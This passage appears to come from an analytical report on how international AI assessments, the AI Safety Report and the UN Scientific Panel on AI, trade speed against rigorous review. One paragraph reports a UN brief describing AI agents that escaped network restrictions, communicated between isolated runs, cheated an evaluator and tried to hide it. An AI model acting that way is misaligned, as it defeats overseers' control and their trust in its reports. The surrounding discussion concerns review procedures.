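If the time horizon doubles every four to seven months, as the UN Panel reports, it grows by 20% to 38% during eight weeks of review. Reviewers can catch much larger errors, such as the IPCC's date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers, which was off by more than three centuries. Most findings also go out of date much more slowly than time horizons. A study of how chatbots affect exam results is still useful after two months, and so is an explanation of why experts disagree. It therefore makes sense to review the reasoning slowly and update the few fast-changing numbers separately.

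### Notes, updates and briefs

Bengio, the Safety Report's chair, first had to deal with late news in the 2025 edition, which the writers finished on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced early results for o3, a model that did much better than its predecessors on difficult tests of programming, science and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a signed note at the front of the report. He wrote that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought the abstract reasoning result was out of reach, and that readers should keep in mind that AI had become more capable since the report was written. He also warned that there was no public evidence yet of how o3 performed in the real world.

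Including the note was better than leaving it out, because without it a report published in late January would have described the technology as it stood before a major advance. But the note relied on results for a model that OpenAI had not released. That early version had scored 76% on ARC-AGI, an abstract reasoning test, within the organisers' cost limit. The version that OpenAI released in April scored 53% at its medium setting, so Bengio's caution was justified. A chair's note weakens independent replication as a safeguard and gives one person's judgement a prominent place in a joint report, though Bengio's signature made it clear that the judgement was his.

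By autumn 2025 the writers had a more regular solution, which was to publish short updates on narrow topics. One in October covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and another in November covered technical safeguards and risk management. A narrow scope makes a quickly written text easier to check, and the full edition in February covered both subjects again after a longer review. But readers of an update see one part of the picture without the other parts that might offset it. Contributors also have less protection, since nothing in the 2024 rules guarantees that the Expert Advisory Panel will see a draft of an update or that a member's dissent will be noted.

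The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can issue thematic briefs, which Oweke says receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual report. The first appeared on 21 September 2026, less than four weeks after METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to the web page for the Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got round network restrictions, communicated between runs meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel's members drew on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research, and they did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

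Outside review might have improved the text. The members explain that they use words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for behaviour, without implying a humanlike mind. Tucker and colleagues point out that the same brief describes agents who "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. A critical reader would have noted that this conflicts with the members' explanation. Tucker and colleagues also ask why the members chose this incident, which an assessor with more time could have compared with several others.

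The press release shows further signs of haste. It prints one sentence of a panel member's quotation twice. It also states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a very broad conclusion to draw mainly from one incident. Yet in the same document, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation", and a company can correct such neglect with traditional methods.

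The members made the brief easy to correct. They promised to post revised versions at the same address, with earlier versions listed below the current one. At the end of September, the panel had posted no revisions and listed no other briefs.

In 2025, Morse and colleagues proposed a more complete procedure, in which a UN panel would release quick reports as preliminary drafts and finalise them after consulting a wider group of experts. The UN Panel has so far adopted only the first half. Its members have published a preliminary report and an unedited brief, but have not given outsiders a deadline for commenting on either. Even a four-week comment period, with published replies, would give outsiders a fair chance to correct a brief without delaying its first release.

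### Living reviews

Medical researchers can keep a whole review up to date with a method that Julian Elliott and colleagues proposed in *Living Systematic Reviews* (2014). Reviewers keep searching after publication and add important new studies as they appear. They decide in advance when to search, often every month, and what kind of result will lead to a new version. Each version is dated and includes an account of what has changed.

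The World Health Organization used this approach for its guideline on COVID-19 drugs. In November 2020 it advised against giving the antiviral remdesivir to hospital patients. In April 2022, after new trials, it recommended the drug for people with milder illness at high risk of hospital admission. Doctors could see the new advice and the trials behind it without waiting for experts to rewrite the whole guideline.

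Frequent updates make false alarms more likely. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated by how much in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers use a test that wrongly finds an effect 5% of the time. If they repeat the test after each similar-sized batch of new data, the chance of at least one false finding grows as follows.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false finding |
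|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

Statisticians can correct for this by setting a stricter standard for each test. An AI panel that updated its reports whenever a model set a new record would have a similar problem, because the highest of many scores is often partly luck. The panel could wait until a second model or laboratory produced a comparable result.

A living review also makes consensus harder to maintain. If 40 members have to agree on every new version, they will be negotiating constantly, and the UN Panel's members are unpaid. They could instead agree once on a sentence and the measurement it reports, and let staff update the number. For example, a sentence on METR's time horizons could stay the same while staff updated the figure, its date and the version of the tests. Members would still have to approve any other change to the sentence.

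The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has already made a similar commitment, promising to update the preliminary report "progressively throughout the year". It has not explained in the report what would prompt an update or who would approve one.

### Dividing the work between two reports

Pouget and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no single institution could be fast, rigorous and inclusive at once. Including more countries makes a process slower, and insisting on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information from companies. They therefore wanted the UN to produce a broad report over several years, with governments closely involved, as at the IPCC, and independent scientists to produce a narrow report on advanced AI every year.

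Two years later, the narrow report exists in roughly the form they wanted. It appears yearly, scientists control the text, and the 2026 edition is even narrower than the last. It still lacks the permanent home they recommended, for which they had considered three hosts: the network of national AI safety institutes, whose future was uncertain; the OECD, which is experienced but somewhat exclusive; and the International Science Council, which has less political baggage but weaker funding. Their doubts about the institutes were reasonable. In 2025 the American government dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain has kept the process going, as they had suggested it might need to.

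No slow, broad report exists. The UN Panel covers a broad subject, but it has an annual deadline, and governments do not review its text. Pouget and colleagues had advised against a purely technical process under the UN because they feared it would dilute the material on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government.

The first fear looks exaggerated so far, since the UN Panel devoted its first brief to loss of control. The second was better founded, because developing countries had wanted a larger role. However, giving governments a larger role would probably not have won over the United States.

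The two bodies thus both work fast and divide the work mainly by subject, though that division is incomplete, because an incident with frontier AI agents falls within the Safety Report's remit. Nobody is doing the long, thorough assessment that some questions need. The UN Panel's members acknowledge that they cannot yet say with confidence whether productivity gains in individual tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy, or how well instruments for governing AI work in practice. A team with three years could study such questions across many countries, and its answers would not be obsolete on publication, whereas a list of model capabilities would be. Governments could commission one such study when they review the panel's arrangements in 2027, without slowing the annual report.

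The plan did not call for Bengio to head both efforts. Pouget and colleagues suggested that the two bodies might share advisers, experts or staff, but warned that linking them too closely could slow the independent report and make the UN process less inclusive. A shared leader can prevent duplication, as the Safety Report's narrower scope shows, but his time is limited. If the Safety Report keeps to its usual schedule, he will have to work on its next edition and the UN Panel's first full report in the first months of 2027. The pressure to cut review short will be greatest then, and he will be involved in that decision for both reports.

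### A conference as the place for consensus

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, separates three tasks: producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus about it. He considers the Safety Report the best synthesis available, but says that its writers identify existing agreement and have no time to build new agreement. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should build consensus and that the Safety Report should communicate the results.

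The conference is large enough to host a debate among thousands of researchers. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers in 2025. Reviewers and authors already debate papers through its online system. If researchers had debated a question there in advance, assessment writers could report the outcome instead of negotiating their own.

Bommasani accepts that the AI industry's influence is a concern, since companies supply many of the participants, some of the leadership and much of the funding. He thinks NeurIPS can manage this the way it handles conflicts of interest among reviewers. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to somebody else, but a field that depends on a few companies has no independent group to turn to. The participants' expertise is also uneven, as they are well placed to judge whether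 a model can break into a network but much less so to predict how AI will affect jobs in Dhaka.

"Procedural principles for consensus-based AI safety assessments" predates the UN Panel. A footnote explains that the paper's comparison omits the panel because its function was unclear and President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might have put it in jeopardy. The panel has since survived American opposition and published a joint text, so the paper's claim that nobody forms consensus on AI policy no longer holds. The paper also argues that parallel efforts can harm consensus by fragmenting it, which is nearly the opposite of the case for two reports. Readers learn more from two groups that disagree openly and explain their reasons than from one that has settled its differences in private.

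NeurIPS would be more useful as a check on the existing bodies than as a replacement for them. The UN Panel's "broad consensus" covers 40 people, and nobody knows how many other researchers share it. The conference's organisers could ask participants to rate the panel's headline findings, limited to those of the eight that concern the technology itself, and to explain any disagreement. NeurIPS is usually held in December, so panel members would have the answers about five months before they meet governments in New York.
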